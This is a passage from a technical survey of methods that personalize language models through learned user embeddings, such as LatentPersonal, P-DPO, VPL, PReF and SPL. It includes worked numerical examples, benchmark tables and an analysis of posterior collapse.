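LatentPersonal, the method in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, works on the weights. It starts with a LoRA that all users share and places a short list of numbers $z_u$ between its two matrices:

$$\Delta W_u = B\,\text{diag}(z_u)\,A = \sum_{i=1}^{r} z_{u,i}\, b_i a_i^\top.$$

Here $b_i$ is a column of $B$, $a_i^\top$ is a row of $A$, and $\text{diag}(z_u)$ is a matrix with the user's numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each product $b_i a_i^\top$ is a change to the weights that proved useful across users during training. The user's numbers set the size and sign of each change.

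Take a LoRA of rank 2, with

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If Ana's numbers are (2, 0.5) and Ben's are (−1, 1), their weight changes are

$$\Delta W_{\text{Ana}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{Ben}} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a hidden state of (1, 1), Ana's change adds (6.5, 0.5) to the layer's output and Ben's adds (−2, 1). Both changes use the same $A$ and $B$. In the experiments, each user has 16 numbers, which apply in every layer that has a LoRA.

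An encoder produces the numbers. The frozen language model first processes each of the user's past exchanges, and the system averages the resulting hidden states into one vector. A small network then outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each of the 16 numbers. During training, the system draws $z_u$ at random from these normal distributions and uses it to predict other exchanges by the same user. The loss is the prediction error plus a penalty:

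$$\mathcal{L} = \text{prediction error} + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\big(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \log \sigma_i^2 - 1\big).$$

This penalty is the information bottleneck. It is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, because then $z_u$ is pure noise and contains nothing about the user. To make Ana's numbers reliably different from Ben's, the encoder must move the means apart or reduce the noise, and either change raises the penalty. For example, a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a penalty of 2.3 before multiplying by $\beta$, which the researchers set to 0.01. Training should therefore keep only details that help predict the user's other exchanges, and discard the topics that happened to come up.

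On HiCUPID, a benchmark of conversations with a personal assistant, removing the penalty lowered ROUGE-1 from 0.416 to 0.268 for users with one past exchange. A penalty a tenth as strong still reached 0.390. The number of entries in $z_u$ mattered much less. Four entries did as well as 16, and 64 did no better.

### Results with one and eight exchanges

The researchers tested LatentPersonal on four benchmarks with users who weren't in the training data. They compared it with Persona-Plug (which uses a single soft-prompt vector), a LoRA fine-tuned on the user's exchanges, Profile-to-PEFT (the hypernetwork that generates a LoRA for each user), and Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning but with the past exchanges in its prompt. The table gives GPT-4.1 mini's scores, from 1 to 10, for how well the content of the answers suited the user.

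| | Exchanges in the prompt | Persona-Plug | Fine-tuned LoRA | Profile-to-PEFT | LatentPersonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCUPID, 1 exchange | 3.85 | 5.15 | 5.57 | 5.64 | 5.95 |
| PRISM, 1 exchange | 4.11 | 4.11 | 4.05 | 4.15 | 4.28 |
| PersonaMem, 1 exchange | 4.87 | 5.17 | 5.97 | 5.74 | 6.14 |
| PIR, 1 exchange | 4.19 | 3.96 | 4.28 | 4.08 | 4.38 |
| HiCUPID, 8 exchanges | 5.52 | 5.95 | 6.26 | 6.17 | 6.24 |
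| PRISM, 8 exchanges | 5.84 | 5.54 | 5.23 | 5.68 | 5.79 |
| PersonaMem, 8 exchanges | 6.39 | 5.88 | 6.40 | 6.37 | 6.42 |
| PIR, 8 exchanges | 6.51 | 6.56 | 6.67 | 6.63 | 6.58 |

With one past exchange, LatentPersonal came first on all four benchmarks. It led the next best method by only 0.10 to 0.31 points, and the 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.3 to 0.4 points either side of each score, so the consistent ranking is stronger evidence than any single lead. With eight exchanges, LatentPersonal led only on PersonaMem, by 0.02 points, and putting the exchanges in the prompt did best on PRISM.

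This pattern makes sense for a method with so few numbers per user. When Ana has little data, limiting her model to combinations of changes that suited other people helps prevent a poor fit from a single example. As her data grow, the same limit may prevent the model from using all of it. With 16 exchanges on PersonaMem, the fine-tuned LoRA scored 7.66 and LatentPersonal 6.64. But with Qwen2.5 instead of Llama, LatentPersonal led by 7.49 to 7.32, so 16 numbers per user aren't always too few.

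LatentPersonal did somewhat better on ROUGE. On HiCUPID with eight exchanges, its ROUGE-1 was 0.416, compared with 0.398 for both the fine-tuned LoRA and Profile-to-PEFT and 0.332 for Persona-Plug. Giving the model another user's embedding lowered its scores, so the embedding carries information about the person.

Computing the numbers took 0.02 seconds for one exchange and 0.07 seconds for eight, while fine-tuning a LoRA took about 0.37 seconds. Persona-Plug needed about 0.001 seconds and generated answers in roughly half the time.

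### The same encoder at different entry points

Comparisons between User-LLM, PerFit and LatentPersonal can't isolate the effect of the entry point, because the systems differ in their data, language models and encoders. One experiment with LatentPersonal comes closer. The researchers kept the encoder's design and the training method but changed what the user's numbers control. In one version, they scale a shared soft prompt. In another, they scale the middle entries of an adapter, a small network whose output the model adds to the hidden state:

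$$h \leftarrow h + W_{\text{up}}\,\text{diag}(z_u)\,\sigma(W_{\text{down}} h),$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The table gives the results on HiCUPID.

| | ROUGE-1, 1 exchange | ROUGE-1, 8 exchanges | Content score, 1 exchange | Content score, 8 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (soft prompt) | 0.371 | 0.373 | 5.76 | 5.94 |
| Hidden states (adapter) | 0.398 | 0.398 | 6.19 | 6.29 |
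| Weights (LoRA) | 0.416 | 0.416 | 5.95 | 6.24 |

Both internal versions beat the soft prompt on every measure, which agrees with most of User-LLM's results. Whether the adapter or the LoRA does better depends on the measure, and the differences between them are within the margin of error. The shared parts differ in size, and the soft prompt has by far the fewest trainable parameters, so some of its disadvantage may come from its size rather than from entering at the input.

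### Capacity, batches and access to the model

The three methods differ greatly in how much they can adapt the model to one person. LatentPersonal stores 16 numbers for Ana, which can only combine changes learned from its training population. If no direction in the shared LoRA corresponds to something she cares about, her numbers can't express it. User-LLM stores more, with 50 vectors of 128 numbers for 50 events, and each token can draw on different events. But its encoder and cross-attention matrices are still learned from everyone's data. PerFit can learn directions that are useful only to Ana if she has enough data, but it requires 65,500 to 786,000 numbers for her in these tests.

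A busy service also has to process requests from many users at once. Graphics processors do this efficiently when one multiplication by shared weights covers the whole batch. LatentPersonal fits this well because the system never has to build $\Delta W_u$. For a hidden state $x$, it can compute

$$\Delta W_u\, x = B\,\big(z_u \odot (Ax)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Everyone in the batch shares the multiplications by $A$ and $B$, and only the cheap step in the middle differs. In the example above, $Ax$ is (3, 1) for both users. Ana's numbers turn it into (6, 0.5) and Ben's into (−3, 1), and multiplying by $B$ gives the same results as before.

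User-LLM's weights are also the same for everyone, so a mixed batch only needs each user's vectors alongside their request. PerFit's second stage is harder to batch because $R$, $W$ and $b$ differ for each user, and the server has to load and apply them separately. The matrices are small and apply to few tokens, so this should be much easier than serving full private LoRAs. None of the three papers measures speed with a mixed batch, so these conclusions are based only on the formulas.

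Like soft prompts, all three methods require access to the model's internals, so they don't work with models that accept only text. User-LLM changes the model the most, because it adds cross-attention throughout the network. PerFit changes the hidden states in a few layers, and LatentPersonal adds one multiplication to an ordinary LoRA. If a service switches language models and has kept its users' histories, it can retrain the shared parts of User-LLM or LatentPersonal and recompute everyone's embeddings. With PerFit, it would also have to repeat the second stage of training for every user.

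## Learning user embeddings from preference comparisons

When a user chooses between two answers from an assistant, the choice gives a little evidence of their taste, even if they have never written a review or built up a viewing history. Several research groups have trained user embeddings on such choices. This data differs from logs and written texts in ways that affect what an embedding can learn.

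A preference comparison records only which of two answers a user liked better, which is at most one bit of information. A language model can learn from a journalist's headlines by trying to reproduce them, but it can't learn from these answers that way, because a language model usually wrote both and the user may not have liked either.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. *PerSPL* (2026) points out that adding the same number to all of one user's scores for one prompt therefore doesn't change the training loss. So the scores can't show whether a user was happier with an answer about mortgages than with one about films.

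Preference comparisons have the advantage of cancelling out a user's strictness, since a critical film rater like Joe would lower both answers' scores equally. Differences in general quality don't cancel out, so if nearly everyone prefers the same answer, a model can predict most choices without knowing who made them.

Two people also rarely judge the same pair of answers. In the PRISM dataset that Kirk and colleagues describe, for example, 1,500 people in 75 countries talked with 21 language models. The participants wrote their own opening prompts and rated up to four answers to each.

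### Looking up an embedding by user ID

Li and colleagues' method, Personalized RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), looks up a user's embedding by user ID instead of using an encoder to compute it from the user's comparisons. It places the embedding before the prompt as a soft prompt, usually ten tokens long. If the user has also written a self-description, the system adds the ordinary token embeddings of that text.

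The simplest version gives each user a separate embedding $o_u$. Another adds a personal offset to a common embedding $e_0$, and a third mixes $K$ shared embeddings $V_1, \dots, V_K$ using $K$ weights for each user:

$$e_u = o_u, \qquad e_u = e_0 + o_u, \qquad e_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k} V_k.$$

When a user's embedding is $e_0$ plus an offset, everyone's comparisons train $e_0$, so the model only has to learn from Ana's comparisons how she differs from the rest. When it is a weighted mix of shared embeddings, training adjusts the shared embeddings and the weights together. If training produced one shared embedding that shortens answers and another that adds formulas, Ana would have a large weight on the first and Ben on the second.

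For 1,500 users, ten soft tokens and a model of width 4,096, separate embeddings take

$$1{,}500 \times 10 \times 4{,}096 = 61{,}440{,}000$$

numbers. A mix of ten shared embeddings takes

$$10 \times 10 \times 4{,}096 + 1{,}500 \times 10 = 409{,}600 + 15{,}000 = 424{,}600,$$

or about 145 times fewer. Each further user adds 10 numbers instead of 40,960.

Both totals are tiny next to a model with eight billion weights, so the main reason to prefer the mix is the scarcity of data per person rather than storage. Li and colleagues had 6,431 training comparisons from PRISM, only a handful per person. That is too few to estimate 40,960 separate numbers well, but it may be enough to place someone among ten shared embeddings.

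### The P-DPO loss

Li and colleagues train the embeddings and the language model together with a personalized form of DPO, which they call P-DPO. For a comparison in which user $u$ preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$, let

$$\Delta(e) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x, e)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, e)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

be the lead that the model gives the preferred answer when it receives the embedding $e$. The loss for that comparison is

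$$-\alpha \log \sigma\big(\Delta(e_u)\big) - (1-\alpha) \log \sigma\big(\Delta(e_0)\big),$$

and training minimizes its average over everyone's comparisons.

The first term is ordinary DPO with the user's embedding in the input. The second uses the same comparison but replaces the user's embedding with the generic one, as if the choice were anonymous. The constant $\alpha$, which was 0.5 in the main experiments, sets the balance between them. Suppose the lead is 2 with Ana's embedding and 0 with the generic one. The loss is then 0.5 × 0.127 + 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.41, mostly from the generic term. Training can't reduce that term much if users like Ben choose the opposite answer equally often.

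The generic term trains $e_0$, which the model uses for unknown users along with their self-description, if they have written one. When Li and colleagues removed the generic term by setting $\alpha$ to 1, accuracy for unknown users fluctuated wildly during training.

### Simulated users who disagree about length

The first test used summaries of Reddit posts and the ten workers who had compared the most of them. Li and colleagues replaced the workers' real choices with simulated ones. They randomly assigned 70% of all workers to always prefer the longer summary and 30% to always prefer the shorter, which put seven of the ten in the first group. The language model was GPT-J, which has six billion weights.

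The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the summary the worker would prefer. The last column covers workers who weren't in the training data, for whom the personalized models used the generic embedding.

| | Prefer long | Prefer short | Unknown workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 74.8% | 25.1% | 55.4% |
| Separate embeddings | 87.1% | 92.0% | 54.8% |
| Common embedding plus offset | 89.3% | 94.4% | 55.3% |
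| Mix of five shared embeddings | 89.2% | 94.8% | 54.6% |
| Mix of two shared embeddings | 82.3% | 51.2% | 55.0% |

Ordinary DPO fit the majority's preferences, consistent with the paper's proof that such training amounts to a majority vote. Most of the embedding methods worked well for both groups, and one soft token per user did nearly as well as ten (88.8% overall compared with 91.0%). The exception was the mix of two shared embeddings. Two should have been enough because the data contained only two tastes, so the poor result probably reflects a failure of training rather than a lack of capacity.

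When the researchers asked the personalized model to summarize 50 posts, it wrote long summaries for the seven users who preferred them and empty ones for the three who preferred short summaries. They count this as correct behaviour. If a user always prefers the shorter of two answers, the Bradley-Terry model puts no limit on the reward for brevity, and an empty summary is the shortest possible. The training data contained no empty summaries, so the model had extrapolated. The result shows that the embeddings had a strong effect, but it also exposes a weakness of comparisons. A real person who likes short summaries still wants a summary, and choices between a longer and a shorter one, however many, would not teach the model when a summary is too short.

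The test was also easy because each worker made about 2,300 perfectly consistent choices, and a single visible property of the text explained all of them.

### Six profiles and a test on PRISM

The second test had six simulated users, who each wanted one kind of answer: written for a schoolchild, written for a PhD student, concise, thorough, friendly or unfriendly. GPT-4 made 8,200 to 9,400 choices for each user. Li and colleagues trained Tulu-7B on these choices without giving it descriptions of the users' tastes. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers to 50 new instructions with those of other models.

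P-DPO's answers beat ordinary DPO's 91% of the time on average. They also beat answers from untrained Tulu with the user's preference stated in the prompt 70% of the time, ranging from 48% for the thorough profile to 90% for the concise one. The researchers call this prompted model an oracle, but it had only a one-sentence description of the preference, whereas P-DPO had thousands of examples of how GPT-4 interprets that description. Because GPT-4 both made the training choices and judged the results, the test measures how well the model learned GPT-4's interpretation of each profile.

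The third test used real choices from PRISM, with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Every version, including ordinary DPO, received the participants' descriptions of themselves. The evaluation covered 76 conversation turns from 20 people, and GPT-4o judged the answers while playing the part of each person. The offset version won 64.5% of the time against ordinary DPO, the mix of ten won 61.8%, and the mix of 100 won 65.8%. All three also won about 61% of the time against the answers the participants had originally chosen.

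These figures are weak evidence for the embeddings. The margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and the gap between the best and worst version is three turns. The researchers counted a tie as a win for both sides, so two equally good models would both score above 50% if there were any ties. Ten of the 20 people weren't in the training data and had no embedding of their own, but the published win rates combine them with the other ten. Some of the gain may therefore not come from personal embeddings.

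A version without the written descriptions won 51.3% of the same 76 turns, but 65.4% of a sample of 256 turns from 70 people. Kirk and colleagues later tested P-DPO on 530 of the real PRISM participants, who only slightly preferred it to a model trained on everyone's pooled choices.

### Inferring an embedding from a few comparisons

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues, uses an encoder instead of a lookup table, so a new user needs only to answer a few questions. For language, it works in four steps:

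1. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a vector, and a small network combines the vectors of the chosen and rejected answers into one vector per comparison.
2. An attention layer combines the user's comparisons and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of the embedding.
3. The system draws an embedding $e_u$ at random from that distribution.
4. A reward model takes $e_u$ together with a new prompt and answer, and outputs a score.

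The encoder outputs a distribution because a few choices are rarely enough to determine what someone likes. If Ana has picked a short, friendly answer over a long, formal one, she may care about length, tone or both. The distribution should stay wide until further choices show which.

Writing $C_u$ for the comparisons that the encoder receives and $q_\phi$ for the distribution it outputs, training maximizes

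$$\sum_u \Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{e_u \sim q_\phi(\cdot \mid C_u)} \sum_{(x,y_1,y_2) \in D_u} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,e_u) - r(x,y_2,e_u)\big) \;-\; \beta\, \text{KL}\big(q_\phi(\cdot \mid C_u) \,\|\, p\big) \Big].$$

The first term is the log-probability that the reward model assigns to the user's actual choices, averaged over random draws of the embedding. It rises when the embedding helps predict those choices. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, is the same kind of penalty as LatentPersonal's and keeps the user's distribution close to a shared distribution $p$.

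The scores can span a much wider range for one user than for another, so training a language model or a robot on them may concentrate on the first user. Poddar and colleagues replace each score with the average probability that the answer would be preferred to each of a sample of other answers, which lies between 0 and 1 for every user.

### VPL's original results

There wasn't enough realistic data from people who disagree, so the researchers simulated users. In the Pets data, two kinds of user agree that birds are the best pets and rabbits the worst but disagree about cats and dogs. The researchers also adapted data from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers scored separately on several qualities, so that each user cares about only one, such as honesty or helpfulness. The table gives the percentage of choices each reward model predicted correctly.

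| | One score for everyone | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, all comparisons (GPT-2) | 94.9 | 100 |
| Pets, only cats against dogs (GPT-2) | 63.3 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two kinds of user (GPT-2) | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| UltraFeedback, two kinds of user (Llama 2) | 47.2 | 76.4 |
| UltraFeedback, four kinds of user (GPT-2) | 53.5 | 61.5 |

In the first row, a model that knew nothing about the user scored 94.9% because the two kinds of user agree about most pets. For the two-user UltraFeedback test, the researchers removed every pair on which the users agreed, so a single score could do no better than chance. The table therefore shows that VPL can tell conflicting users apart, but the gain would be smaller in ordinary data, where people often agree. When all the choices came from one kind of user, VPL and the single score both reached about 77%.

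The encoder's task was also easy, because it only had to sort users into two or four kinds from up to eight answers to a small fixed set of questions. VPL still beat the single score when the researchers reversed a quarter of those answers to simulate mistakes.

The paper lists $\beta$ as zero for the UltraFeedback experiments. This removes the penalty, so nothing in the objective discourages the encoder from shrinking the noise until each user's distribution is almost a single point. The experiments therefore support inferring an embedding from comparisons, but they don't test the variational part of the method. The researchers also didn't generate any text with VPL. Their language experiments only predict choices, and the experiments that change behaviour use simulated robots. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,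 later found that VPL's reward model can ignore the embedding altogether.

### Reward factorization is matrix factorization

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, make a stronger assumption about how people differ. Their method, PReF, learns $J$ base reward functions that all users share, and each user's reward is a weighted sum of them:

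$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} e_{u,j}\, \phi_j(x,y) = e_u \cdot \phi(x,y).$$

The user embedding is the list of weights, which has six or eight entries in the experiments. Suppose there are only two base functions, one for brevity and one for formality, and the first of two answers scores one point higher on brevity and one point lower on formality. If Ana's weights are (2, 0.5), the first answer scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points higher for her, and she has an 82% chance of choosing it. If Ben's weights are (−2, 1), it scores 3 points lower for him, and he has a 5% chance of choosing it.

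To see the connection with film ratings, put the choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. A cell contains 1 if the user chose the first answer and 0 if they chose the second. If $d_m$ is the difference in base scores between the two answers of pair $m$, the model's prediction for a cell is

$$P_{um} = \sigma(e_u \cdot d_m).$$

This is matrix factorization, with the dot product passed through $\sigma$ to give a probability. The pair of answers takes the place of the film. The main change is that a neural network computes $d_m$ from the text instead of looking it up, so the system can score answers that nobody has judged. Li and colleagues mention the same formula as one way to build a personalized reward model, and *LoRe* (2025) develops a similar low-rank method.

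As is common with factorization, many combinations of weights and base functions give identical predictions. For example, doubling every base score and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged, as does mixing the base functions and adjusting the weights to match. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this made training unstable, so they start it from a standard factorization of the table and penalize large weights. Because the base functions can mix freely, no single one has a fixed meaning. However, when GPT-4 labelled the main directions in which the learned scores varied, its labels included contrasts such as informal versus formal and concise versus elaborate, which were among the traits used to create the data.

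### Ten questions for a new user

Once training has fixed the base functions, PReF has to find only a new user's weights. It minimizes

$$-\sum_{s=1}^{t} \log \sigma(e_u \cdot d_s) + \frac{\beta}{2}\|e_u\|^2,$$

where $d_s$ is the difference in base scores between the answer the user chose in comparison $s$ and the one they rejected. This is ordinary logistic regression and has a single best solution, much like the step in matrix factorization that holds the film vectors fixed. The penalty makes it possible to estimate eight weights from ten or even five choices.

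PReF also picks its questions. After each choice, it updates the matrix

$$H = \beta I + \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\, d_s d_s^\top,$$

where $p_s$ is the predicted probability of the choice in comparison $s$, and then looks for a pair of answers with a large value of $\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}$. Suppose Ana has made four choices between answers that differed by one point in brevity and not at all in formality. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and each choice adds 0.25, the most it can, $H$ has 1.1 on its diagonal for brevity and 0.1 for formality. Another pair that differs by one point in brevity scores 0.95, while one that differs by one point in formality scores 3.16, so PReF asks about formality next. In the paper's tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

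In the main simulated test, GPT-4o made choices for 84 users, each with two traits, such as verbose and polite. PReF's answers beat the unpersonalized model's 77% of the time after 5 choices, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. VPL reached 78%, 80% and 80%, so it did about as well at first but improved less with further choices. A reward model trained only on one user's choices needed more than 500 of them to reach full performance.

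Shenfeld and colleagues also used PRISM, but they couldn't factorize the real choices because no two people had judged the same pair of responses. Instead, they had GPT-4o play the participants and make about 110,000 new choices. Their PRISM results are therefore for simulated people based on descriptions of real participants.

### The 67% win rate

PReF's test on real people involved 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. An appendix gives results for 25 of them. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF learned the person's weights from the first 15 choices, and each of the last 15 pairs contained a personalized answer and an ordinary one from GPT-4o. Volunteers preferred the personalized answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The paper's abstract gives this figure just after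 stating that PReF needs only 10 responses, but the volunteers had given 15.

The researchers couldn't change GPT-4o's weights, and they used the embedding only to score its answers. They had GPT-4o revise its ordinary answer many times with randomly chosen traits, and PReF picked the revision with the highest score for that volunteer. This works with any model that accepts text, but it requires generating many answers to use one.

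No volunteer saw revisions chosen with someone else's weights, so the test can't show whether personalization made the answers better or they were just better in general. For example, if most volunteers liked engaging answers, a method that picked the same revision for everyone might also have beaten GPT-4o. Some volunteers nearly always preferred the personalized answer, while others were close to indifferent, possibly because the base functions came from simulated users and covered only seven pairs of opposite traits.

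### How the methods fared in later comparisons

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its method, VRF, uses an encoder to output a distribution for each user, as in VPL, then converts that distribution into weights on shared reward functions, as in PReF. The paper compares VRF with earlier methods on PersonalLLM, a benchmark with simulated users, and on PRISM, which contains real users' choices. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly. The PersonalLLM results are for the setting in which users differ most.

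| | PersonalLLM, users in training | PersonalLLM, new users | PRISM, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for everyone | 90.3 | 90.5 | 60.1 |
| LoRe | 89.4 | 88.6 | 60.0 |
| PReF | 94.4 | 81.1 | |
| VRF | 95.6 | 95.1 | 61.8 |

PReF did well for people in its training data but worse than no personalization for new users, whom its ten questions are meant to serve. Lee and colleagues gave each method a ready-made set of comparisons for each new user, so PReF presumably couldn't choose its questions, which may explain part of the drop. VPL did worse than the single score on both benchmarks. An encoder is clearly faster, though. VRF computed a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, not counting the language model's pass over the comparisons, while the methods that fit weights by optimization took 83 to 114 milliseconds.

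On PRISM, the best method beat the single score by only 1.7 percentage points, whereas Li and colleagues' embeddings had raised accuracy from 59% to 91% for the ten simulated workers. PRISM's participants averaged fewer than six conversations each, and real people, unlike simulated users, don't choose by one or two fixed rules.

A wider distribution can at least indicate when there is too little data. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer a distribution over a user's weights and use its mean to merge several models, each trained for a different reward. With 10 comparisons, their 90% intervals contained the true weight 88.9% of the time, although only in simulations that followed the method's assumptions.

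Predicting choices well also doesn't guarantee better answers. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) criticizes the field for assuming that it does. P-DPO's empty summaries are an extreme example of what can go wrong. Comparisons may not be necessary when a user has left other records. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a ranking model that needed no labelled comparisons from the user picked answers about as well on all three datasets as VPL, the strongest method of this kind in that test.

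## When the trained model ignores the user embedding

VPL's reward model receives a user embedding with every prompt and answer, but nothing in its training forces it to use that embedding. If it gives each answer the same score for every user, the system works like an ordinary single-score model and the encoder has no effect.

This is most likely when people mostly agree. Suppose Ana and Ben prefer the same answer in nine pairs out of ten and opposite answers in the tenth. A reward model that ignores the user can give the right choice a probability of 99% in the nine shared pairs, but only 50% in the contested one. Its average loss is

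$$0.9 \times 0.010 + 0.1 \times 0.693 = 0.078.$$

Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. A model that used the embedding well enough to assign 99% probability to the correct choice in every pair would have a loss of 0.010. A model can achieve 90% of that improvement without using the embedding.

VPL's objective can then make the embedding useless. It has one term for predicting the user's choices and a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving the user's distribution away from the shared distribution $p$. If the reward model ignores $e_u$, the prediction term is the same whatever the encoder outputs. Changing the encoder can then improve the objective only by shrinking the penalty, which reaches zero when the encoder outputs $p$ for every user. The embedding is now pure noise, so using it would not improve the reward model's predictions. This failure is called posterior collapse, after the "posterior",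 the distribution that the encoder infers from a user's choices. It was already known from variational autoencoders, the type of model VPL is based on.

A strong penalty can even make collapse the best solution. To tell Ana and Ben apart, the encoder could give one entry of the embedding a mean of 2 for Ana and −2 for Ben, with a standard deviation of 0.5. This adds a penalty of $2.3\beta$ per user, while the better predictions reduce the loss by 0.068 per comparison. If $\beta$ is 1, using the embedding lowers the total loss only for users with at least 34 comparisons.

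### Reversing every choice

Kim and Kim found posterior collapse when they trained VPL with Llama models of three and eight billion parameters. In one test, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in every one of a user's comparisons and gave the result to the encoder. The prompts and answers stay the same, but the preferences are exactly reversed. If the embedding doesn't change, it contains no information about what the user prefers.

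In this test on the Pets data, reversing the choices flipped the sign of the smaller model's mean embedding, for example from (0.8, −0.3) to roughly (−0.8, 0.3), and left the standard deviations unchanged. The sign flip makes sense because in a reward of the form $e_u \cdot \phi(x,y)$, replacing $e_u$ with $-e_u$ reverses every predicted choice. With the larger model, the original and reversed embeddings became identical during training. But the larger model didn't collapse completely in every setting. In the paper's main comparison, it correctly predicted 75.3% of choices on the Pets data, compared with 60.7% for a model with no user information.

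A developer can run this test on real data without knowing what any user wants, but it checks only the encoder. To check the reward model, Kim and Kim replaced users' embeddings with random noise and measured how much worse the model predicted those users' choices. VPL's reward model did about as well with noise as with the real embeddings.

They also counted active dimensions, the entries of the embedding whose mean has a variance above 0.005 across users. An entry with a mean of 0.3 for half the users and −0.3 for the rest has a variance of 0.09, so it is active. If no entries are active, all users have practically the same embedding.

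The table gives results for the eight-billion-weight model on the simulated UltraFeedback users. SPL is Kim and Kim's own method.

| | Two preference types | Four preference types |
|---|---|---|
| One score for everyone, accuracy | 62.59% | 57.40% |
| VPL, accuracy | 62.66% | 57.14% |
| VPL, active dimensions | 91% | 0% |
| SPL, accuracy | 63.71% | 62.21% |
| SPL, active dimensions | 97% | 96% |

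With four preference types, VPL had no active dimensions for either model at any of the three penalty weights tested. With two types, 91% of its dimensions were active, yet it predicted choices no better than a single score. Active dimensions therefore show that the embeddings differ, but they don't show that the differences are useful. The differences may reflect the subjects of the prompts in each user's comparisons.

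### Why a smaller penalty isn't enough

The penalty weights in these experiments ranged from 0.0000003 to 0.00003. Even at the highest weight, separating Ana from Ben as above would add a penalty of only about 0.00007, roughly a thousandth of the amount by which it reduces the loss on a single comparison. On the two-type data, VPL had no active dimensions at the lowest weight, but around 90% of its dimensions were active at a weight ten times higher. An excessive penalty therefore can't be the main reason the model ignores the embedding.

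Kim and Kim's other explanation fits better. Choices between long texts are noisy and hard to compress, so the encoder's early output is of little use to the reward model, which learns to rely on the prompt and answers instead. After that, nothing counteracts the penalty, even if it is tiny. In a run that collapsed, the embeddings contained some information at first, then drifted towards noise.

This also helps explain why Poddar and colleagues got better results from VPL on four preference types. They set the penalty to zero and removed every pair on which all the simulated users agreed. Kim and Kim seem to have kept those pairs, which the reward model can learn without the embedding. Their four-type data has 111,272 training samples, compared with about 30,000 in the original. On their two-type data, a model that gives every user the same score reaches 62%, compared with 50% on the original.

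A penalty can also help, as it did for LatentPersonal in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*. Without it, adding past exchanges lowered the score for how well an answer's style suited the user, from 4.72 with one exchange to 4.12 with 16.

### Swap-guided Preference Learning

Kim and Kim's remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), turns the reversed-choice test into part of the training. It adds three components to VPL.

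One is a loss that rewards mirrored embeddings. Let $\mu$ and $\ell$ be the means and log-variances that the encoder outputs for a user, and $\mu'$ and $\ell'$ those for the same user with every choice reversed. The added loss is a small constant times

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu')\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell')\big),$$

where $\cos$ is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, and $\eta$ is 0.1. If Ana's mean is (1, −2) and her reversed mean is (−1, 2), the first part is zero. If reversing her choices leaves the mean at (1, −2), the first part is 1. The reward model itself never trains on the reversed choices, which is sensible, since an imaginary user who always prefers the worse answer would teach it bad habits.

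Another component, the split flow, changes the shape of the embedding's distribution. VPL describes each user with a bell curve for every entry. SPL draws a sample $z_0$ from such a distribution and transforms it in two steps, each of the form

$$z_k = m_k(z_{k-1}, c_d) + s_k(z_{k-1}, c_s) \odot z_{k-1},$$

so that the result can have a more complicated shape, such as several separate peaks. The networks $m_k$ and $s_k$ set the shift and the scale. They use an additional vector $c$ that the encoder computes from the user's choices, and its counterpart $c'$ from the reversed choices:

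$$c_d = \tfrac{1}{2}(c - c'), \qquad c_s = \tfrac{1}{2}(c + c').$$

If $c$ is (3, 1) and $c'$ is (−1, 1), then $c_d$ is (2, 0) and $c_s$ is (1, 1). Reversing the choices flips the sign of $c_d$ but does not change $c_s$. Information about the direction of a user's preferences therefore controls the shift, while background information controls the scale.

The last component, adaptive conditioning, changes how the reward model uses the embedding. VPL concatenates the embedding with the representation of the prompt and answer. SPL uses the embedding to scale and shift each entry of that representation, so it can have a large effect when it is informative and little effect when it isn't.

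On the four-type data with the larger model, the split flow mattered most. Without it, accuracy stayed near 57% with no active dimensions, even when both other components were used. The flow alone gave 59.1%, and adding either of the others raised accuracy to about 62.1%. All three together gave 62.2%, so the mirroring loss added almost nothing to the other two. The mirroring loss mattered more with the smaller model, where removing it lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%. With the larger model, SPL needed less than 1% more computing time than VPL.

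### How realistic are the preference types?

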